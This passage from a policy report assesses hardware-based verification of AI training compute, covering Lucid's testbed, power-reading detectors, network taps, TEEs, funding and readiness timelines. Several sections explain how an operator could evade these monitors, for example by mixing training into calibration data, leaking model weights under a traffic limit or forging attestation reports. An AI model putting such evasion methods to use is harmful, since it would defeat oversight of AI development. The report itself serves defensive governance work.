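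Meeting the first target would show that the estimator works on honest jobs. Missing it would be more informative, since a system that can't estimate honest work within 10% has little chance of estimating disguised work. The most useful result would be how much hidden computation the attackers ran before the Assurance Node detected it, but Lucid hasn't set a target for that.

Even a true limit of 10% would allow hidden work equal to the output of 10,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s. In a month, that many chips could do very roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

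### Matching the power readings to the manifest

Power readings can also help show what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200. Their software told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen. It did worse when the operator updated only a small part of a model and mixed those updates with inference. Without examples of this trick, it caught 48–88% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

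Gargiulo and Kulp used an outside probe because an operator's software can forge a GPU's own power readings or replay old ones. Lucid's control module signs its readings, which should stop anyone from changing them afterwards. But the signature doesn't help if the sensor was already wrong, so the attackers should try to feed the module false readings as well as steal its key.

Lucid's comparison with the manifest resembles a method that Kimpson tested on one H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). The verifier records the current during permitted work, then looks for current that differs from that recording. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden between inference jobs, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The experiment used a small model, and the operator didn't adapt the hidden training to evade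 the detector.

The method depends heavily on the calibration recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the five-second samples in that recording would exceed it. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 honest ones raised the threshold so much that the detector missed one hidden training run completely. Honest work set off no extra alarms, so the verifier would have had no warning. An operator could therefore hide training from the detector by running 90 seconds of it during about half an hour of calibration. The institute's attackers should try this, because Lucid will also need a record of normal work.

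False alarms could be a problem too. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that three different tests scored inference as training when requests arrived in regular bursts. A research institute's servers may well be busy at regular intervals for innocent reasons.

### Moved GPUs and excess traffic

The second target is harder to interpret than it looks, because the control module identifies the server, not its location. If someone moved a whole server to another building, its module would move with it and still report the correct identity. TEEs don't solve this because, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out, attestation reports from Intel's and AMD's processors don't include the machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* proposes adding a second signature from the cloud provider, but that doesn't help when the provider is the one under suspicion.

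In Lucid's design, an auditor checks the server's location against its hardware identity, so detecting a mismatch might take as long as the gap between audits. Lucid also contributes to Sovereignty Certificates, which use physical limits on signal speed. But MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a page from a research training programme, still lists working out which guarantees hold in real network conditions as a possible project.

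A pass would mean much more if Lucid reported how far the attackers moved the GPUs and how long the system took to detect the moves. Lucid would also need to report false alarms, because none of the four targets limits them, and a detector that raised an alarm every hour would catch every move.

For the third target, the attackers might try to send data around the network card or overload it so that it miscounts. If they fail, Lucid will have good evidence that its devices measure traffic correctly. But an operator could also leak data while staying under the limit. If the limit were one megabyte per second and legitimate answers used half of it, the other half could carry 43 gigabytes a day. At that rate, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at 140 gigabytes, would take a little over three days to send.

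The network card misses work that stays inside one server, such as eight H100s training a small model over NVLink, just as a tap at the edge of a cluster misses traffic within the cluster. Detecting that job would depend on the power readings and attestation reports. Training across both servers should be easier to detect because the GPUs would have to send large amounts of data through the monitored cards.

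### The model check has no target of its own

Lucid will rely on TEEs to show which model is loaded, but it hasn't set a separate pass mark for this claim. A way to forge a report would presumably count as a vulnerability, so the fourth target covers the claim indirectly.

A newer method could provide a comparison. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply, which can be checked without trusting a TEE. On an H100, the type of GPU in Lucid's servers, the software can prove about 110 tokens per second for a model with 400 billion parameters. It needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, so proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the total GPU time.

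Proofs of this kind can't show what else the GPUs did. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the written protocol, its formal version and the working code match exactly. Even so, a random sample of proofs could help catch an operator who had learned to forge attestation reports.

### Repairing every serious flaw

Lucid's fourth target depends on how hard the attackers look. If they find nothing, Lucid passes without repairing anything.

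What the testbed shows will also depend on how testers rate the flaws they find. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, gives lower scores to attacks that need physical access, because fewer people can carry them out. Under version 3.1, an easy physical attack that gives full control of one component scores 6.8 out of 10 if the damage stays within that component, just below the 7.0 threshold for a "High" rating. Lucid could therefore meet its target without fixing a flaw that any dishonest data centre owner could use. The institute would do better to rate each flaw by whether it lets an operator obtain a false receipt.

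Lucid may be unable to fix some flaws, such as the one behind TEE.fail. If the institute's team used that attack to forge a report, Lucid would have to add physical protection or stop relying on that report. Publishing the result would still be useful because it would show whether the power and network checks could catch an operator after attestation had failed.

### From two servers to 12,500

Lucid says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The company has no solution yet for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, and expects the hardest parts to be handling the number of devices in the data path and checking that workers installed them properly. At eight GPUs per server, such a cluster has 12,500 servers. One control module and one network card for each would make 25,000 devices. If one inspector needed an hour per server, checking the whole cluster once would take more than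 six years of full-time work.

The testbed won't remove side channels either. Lucid aims to measure how much information can leak through them and set an upper limit.

Lucid plans to publish its manifest and receipt formats, test methods, installation instructions and an open-source reference design. Other teams could then repeat the attacks on larger clusters or replace the parts that failed.

They would still get no evidence about machines the operator hasn't declared, as Lucid acknowledges. Amodo would combine technical checks with intelligence work, whistleblowers and audits, which have a better chance of finding such machines.

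## Who pays for this work, and who would buy the result?

A project like Lucid's needs expensive servers and at least 18 months of wages. Charitable donors are the main known funders of governance hardware. The grants that funders have listed publicly total about $5 million, all from 2024, and about 70% of that came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Investors have put far more into confidential computing companies, but those companies' customers mostly want privacy and protection from hackers, and few need evidence that remains reliable even if the hardware's owner is dishonest.

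### The 2024 grants

The largest known source of funding is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round for FlexHEG. The fund recommended $4.1 million in grants, which Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson paid for. The table gives the amounts in thousands of dollars.

| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | 1,094 | 0 | 135 | 1,229 |
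| Earendil, Security Layers project | 682 | 0 | 96 | 778 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure project | 547 | 0 | 17 | 564 |
| University of Southern California | 0 | 493 | 19 | 512 |
| TamperSec | 376 | 0 | 85 | 461 |
| Oregon State University | 0 | 254 | 17 | 271 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | 0 | 209 | 24 | 233 |
| Mila, a Quebec AI institute | 0 | 23 | 6 | 29 |
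| Center for AI Safety | 0 | 21 | 1 | 22 |

All of Tallinn's money went to three companies, Amodo, Earendil and TamperSec, which together received about three-quarters of the total. FLI's million went to universities and nonprofits. These grants are recommendations, and the fund warned that some might fall through for practical reasons.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for "compelling prototypes within 12 months" and offered to pay extra for faster work. It wanted designs that would make large-scale attacks unattractive even to a state. Recipients had to release their work as open source by default, except for tamper-evident parts that publication might weaken. This exception may help explain why TamperSec has published so little, although a company can report how an enclosure performed without explaining how to defeat it.

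Applicants also had to propose delivery dates and conditions for success. But the public list describes every grant as general support, so outsiders can't tell what Amodo or TamperSec promised to deliver.

Tallinn paid for more FlexHEG work through a separate committee that chooses its own projects and doesn't take applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page confirms the $500,000 for Saturn Data. It also lists $200,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure and two identical entries of $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros, all for FlexHEG prototyping. These grants total $900,000, or $800,000 if the second Lagerros entry is a duplicate.

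There is little sign that this funding continued. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in general grants, none of them to Amodo, Earendil, TamperSec or Saturn Data. That round did support policy research at RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), both of which have written about hardware governance. As of May 2026, the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* listed no second FlexHEG round. The four companies may have found other donors, or may not have applied.

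### Sums that are harder to confirm

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, expected to give between $2 million and $10 million to hardware projects. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed to applications in June 2025, invited work on location checks, offline licensing, limits on network speed and enclosures that fit existing NVIDIA GPUs. Longview also offered to pay teams to attack these devices, work that few customers have a reason to fund.

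Longview Philanthropy was also considering $2 million to $10 million in initial funding for a new organisation that would produce working FlexHEGs within two to three years. There appears to be no public list of awards under either heading. In a later review, Longview said it had directed more than $50 million to over 50 projects in 2025 and had "helped catalyze" the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms, but it did not say how much of the money went to that field. The call is therefore evidence only of interest, so its budget should not be counted in the $5 million total.

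FLI's $1 million contribution to the FlexHEG round is well documented, but neither FLI nor its partner Mithril Security appears to have published how much FLI paid, if anything, towards AIGovTool and AICert.

Mithril's best-documented funding is a first investment round of €1.2 million. CyberImpact and Polytechnique Venture, both French, led the round with ITFarm, a Japanese fund based in Silicon Valley. An incubator at the University of California, Berkeley, also invested, according to Help Net Security's *Mithril Security raises €1.2 million to protect data privacy in AI*. Nordic 9's *Mithril Security raises €1.2M in a pre-seed round backed by Auriga Partners* (2023) dates the deal to May 2023 and converts the sum to $1.31 million.

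Longterm Wiki's *Mithril Security* lists a higher figure of $1.7 million but marks it as unverifiable. Mithril also won a grant of unpublished size from OpenAI, but the grant probably doesn't account for the $390,000 difference. The whole grant programme launched with $1 million, to be awarded in increments of $10,000, according to SC Media's *New $1M cybersecurity grant unveiled by OpenAI*. It had received more than 600 applications by the time OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) confirmed Mithril as a recipient.

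Lucid Computing's investors and the size of any investment are unconfirmed. The British government agency ARIA commissioned Petrie and Aarne's design paper, and a government-funded institute is due to host Lucid's testbed, but the size of each contribution is also unconfirmed.

### What these budgets can test

If a server with eight H100 GPUs costs $300,000 (a round figure, since prices vary a lot), the whole FlexHEG round would buy 13 of them, with almost nothing left for wages. TamperSec's grant would buy one and leave $161,000, enough to employ perhaps one engineer for a year.

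A team that works only on software can rent a server by the hour, as Mithril did. A team building an enclosure can't, because no cloud company will let a tenant drill into its machines. Destructive tests are particularly expensive. Suppose a team wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its enclosure fails to disable the chip in fewer than one break-in out of 20. If the enclosure passes every time, the team needs *n* trials, where

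0.95<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05,

which gives *n* = 59. At an eighth of the server's price, each GPU costs $37,500, and 59 of them cost about $2.2 million. No recipient in the FlexHEG round got that much. The team could use broken or obsolete boards for most of the trials, but it would still need some working GPUs to check the cooling and to confirm that a triggered response really does disable the chip.

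These budgets could fund a pilot on the scale of Lucid's. Two servers would cost $600,000. Three engineers and three attackers, at $150,000 a year each, would cost another $1.35 million over 18 months. The FlexHEG round could have paid for two such projects and nothing else. Lucid avoids much of the equipment cost by hosting its pilot on an institute's existing servers.

### Grants, investors and contracts

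Donors can pay for things that no customer wants yet. For example, no cloud customer would ask for a cluster that stops for 43 minutes to erase its memory, but a treaty verifier might. Amodo has published work on memory wipes and network taps, including an account of a mistake in its own calculations. General support lets a firm do this kind of work, and open publication lets both sides of a future agreement examine the designs.

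The weakness of grants is that nobody has to finish the product. The think tank IFP argues that disconnected academic grants tend to produce slow, scattered work with little relevance to the latest hardware. The FlexHEG round fits that criticism, since it divided its money among eight recipients and no complete device has appeared in public.

IFP would prefer a single programme of about $30 million over three years, run either like the US defence research agency DARPA or by a new nonprofit with its own engineers. It would aim for level 5 or 6 on the nine-point readiness scale, where a prototype works in a relevant environment, and industry would then take over. The Survival and Flourishing Fund probably asked for too much in its round, where it hoped to reach level 6 or 7 with a seventh of the money and a third of the time.

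Investors need a product that customers will buy soon. When Mithril raised its €1.2 million, it was promoting BlindBox, a tool for using language models without exposing confidential data. Help Net Security reports that the company hoped to do for data analysis what HTTPS had done for the web, and planned to raise more money by the end of the year. There is no confirmed record of a second round. By early 2024 Mithril had turned to AI agents, and H Company later bought it. H had raised $220 million in May 2024 to build agents, according to Sifted. That is more than 50 times the size of the FlexHEG round. Mithril was small and had few paying customers, which gave it a strong reason to work on what investors were funding.

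OpenAI's grant was closer to Mithril's original work. According to Huynh's *Mithril Security is supported by OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant to build Confidential AI*, it paid for a way to run large AI services on Azure GPUs, with a TPM to measure the software at startup. The code had to be open source. But the grant was meant to reassure users who sent data to AI companies. A governance tool could reuse the results only because a regulator also needs to know what software a machine is running.

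Opaque is an example of how much investors will put into a product with business customers. By its own figures, it raised $24 million in February 2026, bringing its total to $55.5 million, about 11 times the known FlexHEG grants. That money paid for a much more mature product than any governance prototype. Taking investors' money also left the technology open to sale, and eight months after the February round an AI developer agreed to buy the company.

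Contract work ends when the client has what it ordered. Quarkslab's audit of BlindAI did not cover the governance tools that Mithril built on BlindAI. ARIA commissioned a detailed design paper, but anyone who wanted the device would have to find more money. Mithril's work with FLI followed a similar pattern, whatever the terms were, since the public code for AIGovTool last changed on the day FLI announced it. A contract for a security product should therefore include several years of maintenance.

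### Who would buy verification?

The most reliable customers are organisations with confidential data. Mithril aimed BlindBox at hospitals, banks, law firms and researchers, who couldn't safely send their records to an outside AI service. Other customers need to keep data within a particular country, which is one use for location certificates. These customers pay today, and their money has helped to make attestation a standard product. But a hospital that uses a cloud service wants to know that its own data are safe, and doesn't need to know whether the cloud company is also training a secret model elsewhere.

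Exporters may become the second group of customers if Congress passes the Chip Security Act. The market for startups could still be small, since the bill's June text would also let companies comply through audits or declarations, and startups would have to compete with monitoring software that NVIDIA gives away. A startup's best argument would be that NVIDIA shouldn't be the only one checking where its own chips went, but the regulator is more likely to care about that than the customer is.

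Longview Philanthropy hoped to help this market develop by funding location software that others could build on, or a company that would run the checks as a service. It considered an error of 100 to 500 km good enough for policy. It also wanted researchers to find out whether an owner could defeat the existing prototype by extracting its keys, which a customer who only needs a certificate has little reason to investigate.

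AI developers have reason to buy some of the same technology, because a copy of a leading model's weights could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a thief. Longview notes that AI companies are hiring specialists in hardware security. They might pay for sealed enclosures and limits on outgoing data. They have less reason to pay for a device that would reveal an undeclared training run, unless it also let them confirm that their competitors weren't doing one.

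IFP thinks demand could be broader than this. It compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers couldn't tell how far a car had travelled and hesitated to buy. Developers could charge more, or sell to more cautious customers, if they could prove that a model had passed its safety tests. The comparison is a good one, but an odometer helps only if the seller can't easily wind it back. IFP also doubts that the market will build the hardware on its own, because no company has the right mix of skills, money and incentives, and much of the benefit would go to the public.

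Governments are the only buyers with a direct interest in catching a determined cheater. They have little to verify for now, because no treaty limits the size of training runs and existing rules rely on developers' own reports. A government might buy equipment before signing an agreement, so as to be ready, but the equipment may sit unused. Arms control often has this problem, since negotiators want proven tools before engineers know what the treaty will require.

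### Why a compliance product may not need to resist a state

The company that buys a compliance product is often the one the product is meant to check. A cloud provider that must prove where its chips are will want the cheapest product the regulator accepts. If two products qualify and one adds a sealed enclosure at $2,000 per server, a provider with 1,250 servers would pay $2.5 million more for that one and receive the same certificate. The enclosure would not benefit an honest provider and would make cheating harder for a dishonest one, so neither has a reason to pay for it.

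Longview borrows a distinction between three kinds of adversary. A *minimal adversary*, such as a typical private company, isn't looking for ways to break the rules. A *covert adversary* will cheat if it expects to get away with it. An *overt adversary*, such as a rival state, may break the rules openly. Longview thinks ordinary methods are enough to check minimal adversaries, and that no hardware is likely to stop overt ones. It therefore wants to fund devices aimed at covert adversaries, who may give up if the risk of getting caught is high enough.

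Most paying customers are minimal adversaries, so companies earn money by building products for the case in which Longview thinks special hardware is least necessary. A product can sell well for years without an adversary opening the server. Its makers could reasonably leave out protection against an ion beam, because that protection would raise the price and make repairs harder.

Export control is a partial exception, because smugglers are covert adversaries with physical access to the chips, a lot of money at stake, and possibly help from a government. But few exporters will volunteer to buy more security than the law requires, so if the Commerce Department accepts a software check, most will buy nothing stronger. A regulator could change this by requiring products to withstand an attack by independent testers before they qualify, which would give every customer a reason to pay for better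 security.

The commercial products are still useful to people working on harder cases, because NVIDIA and the CPU makers have already paid for the basic attestation hardware, which no donor could have afforded to put in every server. A governance team can spend its smaller budget on the missing physical protection and on attacks, but it can't assume that sales of existing products will eventually pay for that work.

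### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The clearest public request for government support is "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter in which leading figures at AI developers asked for pacing tools. Amodo cites the letter and builds such tools, so it has an interest in treating the letter as a sign of demand. Still, the signatories work at companies that would have to install the equipment, so their support is more significant than another appeal from researchers.

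No confirmed grant, contract or government purchase has resulted from the letter. Officials may have begun work in private, and public procurement often takes longer than a few months. Still, an expression of support doesn't give a small firm money to pay its engineers. For a company like Amodo or TamperSec, the first useful sign would be a published tender that specifies which claims the equipment must prove, who will attack it and how much the government will pay.

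## How close are the demonstrations to use against a determined cheater?

A government writing such a tender would need a way to compare products. Engineers usually use technology readiness levels, the nine-point scale on which FlexHEG's designers rated their components. NASA developed the scale for spacecraft, and it runs from a scientific principle at level 1 to a device that has worked on real missions at level 9.

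The technology readiness scale suits spacecraft because the hazards of space don't adapt to the design. A part that survives vacuum and radiation on one flight will probably survive them on the next. But a cheater looks for conditions that the designers never tried, so a device can reach level 9, the top of the scale, and still fail once its owner has a reason to attack it.

TEEs, for example, are at level 9 for a bank that trusts the building's owner. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, the nonprofit where Cankaya works, notes that Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and China's Tencent all offer confidential virtual machines. Level 9 doesn't describe the technology's readiness for a regulator that distrusts the owner, because researchers have forged TEE reports using about $1,000 of equipment.

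Nothing in the scale forbids an assessor from treating the attacker as part of the environment, but people who work on verification haven't settled how to do this. One of the questions in the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* is how to evaluate these mechanisms against specified attackers who try evasion and spoofing.

### Six questions to ask about a prototype

1. *Which exact claim did the test check?* O’Gara and colleagues list the amount of computing, the data, the training technique and the deployments of a model as separate things that hardware might report. Evidence about one may be no help with the others.
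2. *Which attacker did the designers plan for?* An operator can open a server that a remote hacker will never touch.
3. *Who did the attacking?* Builders tend to test the attacks they have already thought of.
4. *How large was the test?* Some faults appear only among thousands of machines.
5. *Was the system doing live work?* Real users send odd requests, and technicians replace parts at inconvenient times.
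6. *Did anyone publish the failures?* Without them, a buyer can't distinguish a strong device from one that nobody has tested hard.

It can be hard to tell exactly what a demonstration claims. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* notes that "hashing all network traffic" could mean hashing each Ethernet packet whole, hashing each frame with its header, hashing only the contents, or first reassembling the contents into longer streams. The choice affects what a cheater can hide. If a tap hashes only the contents, it keeps no record of a message hidden in the headers. Hashing the headers too means the prover has to store them exactly as they were at the tap, although routers rewrite some of them along the way. Reassembling the contents makes a later replay easier but requires more software inside the tap, which gives an attacker more code to target.

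The table applies the six questions to the main systems as they stood in late 2026.

| System | Exact claim | Intended attacker | Who has publicly attacked it | Scale | Live work? | Failures published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril's AIGovTool | A borrower used a model only within its quota | A borrower who controls the operating system | Nobody, though Quarkslab audited an early version of BlindAI, the software underneath | One CPU server | No | Audit findings and known limits |
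| Mithril's AICert | This code fine-tuned this model on this data | A developer who rents a cloud machine | Nobody | One virtual machine | No | Known limits only |
| NVIDIA's location software | This GPU is in a particular country | Not stated | Nobody | Over 100,000 GPUs, by NVIDIA's count | Yes | No |
| Commercial TEEs | This machine started this software | A hacker, or cloud staff who don't open the server | Outside researchers, some with physical access | Large commercial clouds, with attacks on single machines | Yes, but researchers attacked them in laboratories | Yes |
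| Amodo's taps and DiFR | A rack served the declared model | A company or state that breaks an agreement | Nobody, though DiFR's developers tried to fool the algorithm | One rack of H200s | Under construction | For DiFR only |
| Amodo's memory wipes | This memory holds only the verifier's data | The machine's owner | Nobody | One Raspberry Pi, plus speed tests on an H200 server | No | A correction to the timings |
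| Sealed enclosures for AI chips | Opening the box disables the chip or leaves a mark | Up to a state | Nobody | Eight trials of explosives on GPUs, but no complete enclosure | No | For the explosives only |
| Lucid's testbed | Where the servers are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded | An operator with physical access | The host institute's team (planned) | Two servers with 16 H100s | Planned | Promised |

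None of these is yet an attacked pilot.

### A published failure can be good evidence

Commercial TEEs have had the worst press of anything in the table, but the evidence on their security is probably the best because people have attacked them in public. A regulator knows roughly what a physical attack costs, how long it takes and that it requires physical access to the server. The regulator can respond with cameras or surprise inspections, or stop relying on the TEE's reports. It can't plan this way for an enclosure that nobody has attacked in public, because the enclosure might be much stronger or might have a flaw that a student could find.

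TEEs also have a limit unrelated to interposers. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes attestation standards, warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* that a hash nobody can interpret has no real value if a state compels a cloud company to install compromised software. The group says that nobody can audit every piece of software and that the only workable approach is to reduce the number of audits needed. A regulator would therefore have to limit how many different programs an operator may run.

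NVIDIA's location software runs at the largest scale but provides the least information about attackers. If NVIDIA published figures from its fleet, they could show how often the checks give false alarms in ordinary use, which no small prototype can show.

The memory wipes are at the other extreme. A Raspberry Pi is a poor model of a data centre, but the protocol treats the machine's owner as the cheater from the start and doesn't depend on a secret inside the chip. This is closer to what a treaty needs than a polished product that trusts the operator. Amodo Design hasn't yet published a time for the challenges that follow the filling of the memory, or worked out how to deliver the erasing software to data centre machines. An outsider could start by connecting a second server with a short cable and trying to answer the challenges from there, which would cost far less than breaking an enclosure.

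### How skilled do the attackers have to be?

Lucid Computing would count a system as tested once it runs in a production-grade data centre and the company has paid a competent team to try to break it. If the design survives, Lucid would consider it ready to develop into a reference design and scale up.

The head of Amodo, writing as tomsmilton, sets a higher standard in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, arguing that red-teaming this equipment takes experience of attack and defence at the level of a nation state. He wants the UK's AI Security Institute to work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and he acknowledges that Amodo stands to benefit. But *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a workshop report that does not focus on Britain, also warns that people easily underestimate what great powers can do in cyberattacks.

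A simple model helps to compare the two standards. Suppose a design has one serious flaw, and a skilled attacker needs *T* hours on average to find it. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the probability that a team misses the flaw after *h* hours is

*P* = e<sup>−*h*/*T*</sup>.

Six people searching for a flaw for a month put in about 1,000 hours. If the flaw takes 5,000 hours to find on average, they have an 82% chance of missing it. A state that assigned fifty people for a year would put in about 90,000 hours and almost certainly find it. When a small team finds nothing, that mainly rules out flaws that are easy to find. The result is still useful, because many companies that might cheat could find only the easy ones.

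Using a state's attackers creates another problem. They may be the best able to break the system, but an intelligence agency that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret and use it later. China also wouldn't accept a clean report from a British team as proof that equipment was safe, and would want its own people to attack it too.

Arms control offers some precedents. According to tomsmilton, the UK ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without exposing secrets. He proposes similar exercises in British data centres, including the national AI computing facilities. He also cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tried out ways of measuring each other's nuclear tests. A similar exercise for AI would let each side attack the same device before either had to rely on it.

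As a first step, he suggests that the AI Security Institute could review the inference pilot Amodo is building in Sheffield, and perhaps try to disguise training as inference. That would test the algorithms more than the hardware, but the institute could do it without funding an outside group.

### Amodo's grades for the field

Amodo keeps a scorecard called the Verification SITREP (military shorthand for "situation report"). It tracks the parts needed to identify a cluster's work by recomputing some of it. Lucid Computing reports that the algorithms have made significant progress, while almost everything needed to turn them into a deployed system has not:

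| Part | What it has to do | Grade reported by Lucid |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the recomputation servers | Stop anyone from altering the replay or stealing the prover's data | Not on track |
| Verification reporting | Get the result to the verifier without leaking anything else | Not on track |
| Tap installation assurance | Confirm that the taps are on the right cables and that no cable avoids them | Not on track |
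| Physical security and audits | Detect people who enter the building or tamper with equipment | Not on track |
| Red-teaming of recomputation | Find out whether a skilled attacker can fool the system | Not started |

Lucid lists no individual parts as on track and doesn't explain how Amodo assigned the grades, which makes the grades harder to interpret. "On track" describes progress against a plan, so it means little without a target date and a specified attacker. A part could be on track for a demonstration next spring and still be ten years from use in a treaty. The SITREP also concentrates on recomputation, so its grades aren't enough to judge how far location checks or sealed enclosures have progressed.

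Amodo is one of the few builders in the field it is grading, and Lucid cites the grades as a reason its own testbed is needed. Both companies gain if funders worry about these gaps. But Amodo's pilot depends on several of the parts it graded poorly, so the grades don't favor its own work.

Researchers have made the most progress on the calculation that checks replies, but a cheater would attack the unfinished parts of the system around it. If a tap is on the wrong cable, DiFR can check every reply correctly and still help a false account of the cluster pass inspection. Even so, it makes sense to develop the calculation first, because there is no reason to build a guarded replay facility before knowing that replay works.

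### What a small prototype can't test

A demonstration may use different parts from the final device. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* explains that a team can make a representative network tap from a smart network card or from a custom FPGA. The card is easier to experiment with, but the FPGA has better security properties. A team that starts with the card and later switches to the FPGA would have to repeat its security tests.

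A factory then has to make thousands of copies, and the verifier has to know that they match the device the attackers tested. Random checks would help, and the arithmetic is the same as for replayed jobs. If a cheater doctored 1% of the control modules, inspecting 300 would probably turn up at least one, provided the inspectors could recognise it. There are fewer taps at the edge of the data centre, but one doctored tap might let a whole model out, so the verifier would have to check them all.

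Two engineers can trace every cable in one rack by hand, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 100,000 cables if each of its 12,500 servers had eight network links. An installation crew that made one mistake per thousand cables would leave 100 taps missing or misplaced, and an inspector couldn't easily tell those mistakes from deliberate tampering.

Cankaya expects taps inside clusters to be rolled out gradually. During the rollout, the prover would know which machines had no taps yet and could use them for secret work. The verifier would need another check on those machines or would have to accept the gap temporarily.

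If interruptions were as frequent per GPU as in Meta's Llama 3 training run, Lucid's sixteen GPUs would stop about five times in 18 months, while a cluster of 100,000 would stop about 54 times a day. If a technician had to open a server after a third of the large cluster's stops, inspectors would have to watch or recheck 18 repairs a day. A cheater could also bring in an implant hidden in a spare part. Five interruptions in a pilot are too few to show whether people would keep following the procedure when they were tired and customers were complaining.

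**False alarms.** A perfect result from a small pilot tells the verifier surprisingly little. Lucid's two servers would have two control modules and two network cards, or six device-years of operation if all four ran for 18 months. With no false alarms in that time, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is

3 / 6 = 0.5 per device per year.

A cluster with 25,000 such devices could therefore still produce about 34 false alarms a day. The true rate might be far lower, but the pilot couldn't establish it.

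Faults can also affect many machines at once. The Trusted Computing Group notes that one bad software update can instantly make a whole fleet unsafe, even if the hardware is trustworthy. A bad update to the monitoring devices could likewise disable a check everywhere or raise thousands of alarms in one morning. The parties would have to decide in advance whether the data centre must stop work until engineers fixed the problem. If it could keep working, a cheater would have a reason to cause such failures.

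Monitoring devices cannot detect undeclared chips that nobody has connected to them. To find such chips, Baker and colleagues suggest using whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, with satellite images as weaker supporting evidence. A hidden site with 10,000 chips at 1,200 watts each would use 12 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to conceal completely. If the owner split the chips across fifty sites, each site's 200 chips would use 240 kilowatts, and the site would look much more like an ordinary server room. But slow connections between the sites would make large training runs harder.

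### Published timelines and their assumptions

The published estimates are hard to compare, because they describe different goals:

| Goal | Published estimate | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Compelling FlexHEG prototypes (2024 memo) | End of 2025, since missed | A consolidated research effort |
| A demonstration of the secure network gateway (Cankaya and colleagues) | A few months of work | A small team and fairly cheap parts, with no test by a hostile state |
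| Lucid's attacked pilot | 18 months | Sixteen GPUs and a willing host |
| A prototype in a relevant environment (IFP) | Three years | One programme with about $30 million |
| A tamper-evident FlexHEG in large-scale use (Petrie and Aarne) | Two to four years from April 2025 | Parts that fit easily with current hardware |
| New security circuits in most leading chips (Petrie and Aarne) | Late 2030 to late 2034 | Chip makers start at the beginning of 2027 |

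The short estimates are for devices that work, and none covers a system that has survived a state's attackers at full scale. Baker and colleagues give the most cautious answer and set no date. They expect cheaters to be able to get around the chip features and the external devices until research and infrastructure have made substantial progress. They base this on a literature review, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews. RAND had not yet put their working paper through formal peer review.

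A shortage of engineers may limit progress more than physics does. tomsmilton estimates that only about 15 full-time engineers worldwide work on this technology, and that fewer than three projects have more than five full-time staff. The parts of a tamper-evident FlexHEG would take 50 to 90 person-years of work, not including the time to combine them. That would occupy all 15 engineers for three to six years, leaving nobody to work on taps or memory wipes.

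More money could shorten this a good deal. The same author estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million, on technical verification for international agreements. A further £10 million would pay for about 67 person-years at £150,000 each, but would leave nothing for GPUs. He wants governments to agree on research programmes and run joint experiments in 2027. That looks possible for small tests like Amodo's if officials start soon, but serious attacks on the equipment would only begin with those experiments.

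Amodo dates the field to a paper published in spring 2020, a month before GPT-3. Six years later, the field has a pilot under construction. This slow progress is weak evidence about what a large programme could do, because hardly anyone was working on the problem for most of that time.

How close the technology is depends on the cheater. Commercial TEEs already provide useful evidence against a remote hacker. A combination of attestation, power readings, seals and audits might be ready in two or three years for use against a company that would cut corners but wouldn't mount a serious hardware attack. That assumes Lucid's project stays on schedule and its attackers find no fundamental flaw.

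Use against a state that can enter its own data centres is much further off. Suppose Lucid's pilot ends in January 2028, and engineers then need a larger pilot, another round of attacks and redesign, and a first full installation. If each step took 18 months, the work would finish in mid-2032. A well-funded programme could overlap some of these steps, but one serious flaw could add years. Anything that needs new circuits inside the chips would take longer to cover most of the world's AI chips.

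Political demand could arrive sooner. tomsmilton quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as suggesting that AI developers may reach their goal in one or two years, though he would prefer five to ten. If the shorter estimate is right, governments would have to start with imperfect equipment and rely heavily on people.

### Can several weak checks replace one strong one?

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually combine six kinds of evidence:

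- Security features inside the chips.
- Network taps.
- Sensors that measure things like power use.
- Protected ways for staff to report violations.
- Interviews with staff.
- The work of national intelligence agencies.

They call these layers "largely independent" and argue that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Using several would give the verifier another chance if one failed.

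If the layers really are independent, even poor ones add up quickly. Suppose each of the six detects a violation only 40% of the time. The chance that all six miss it is

0.6<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.05,

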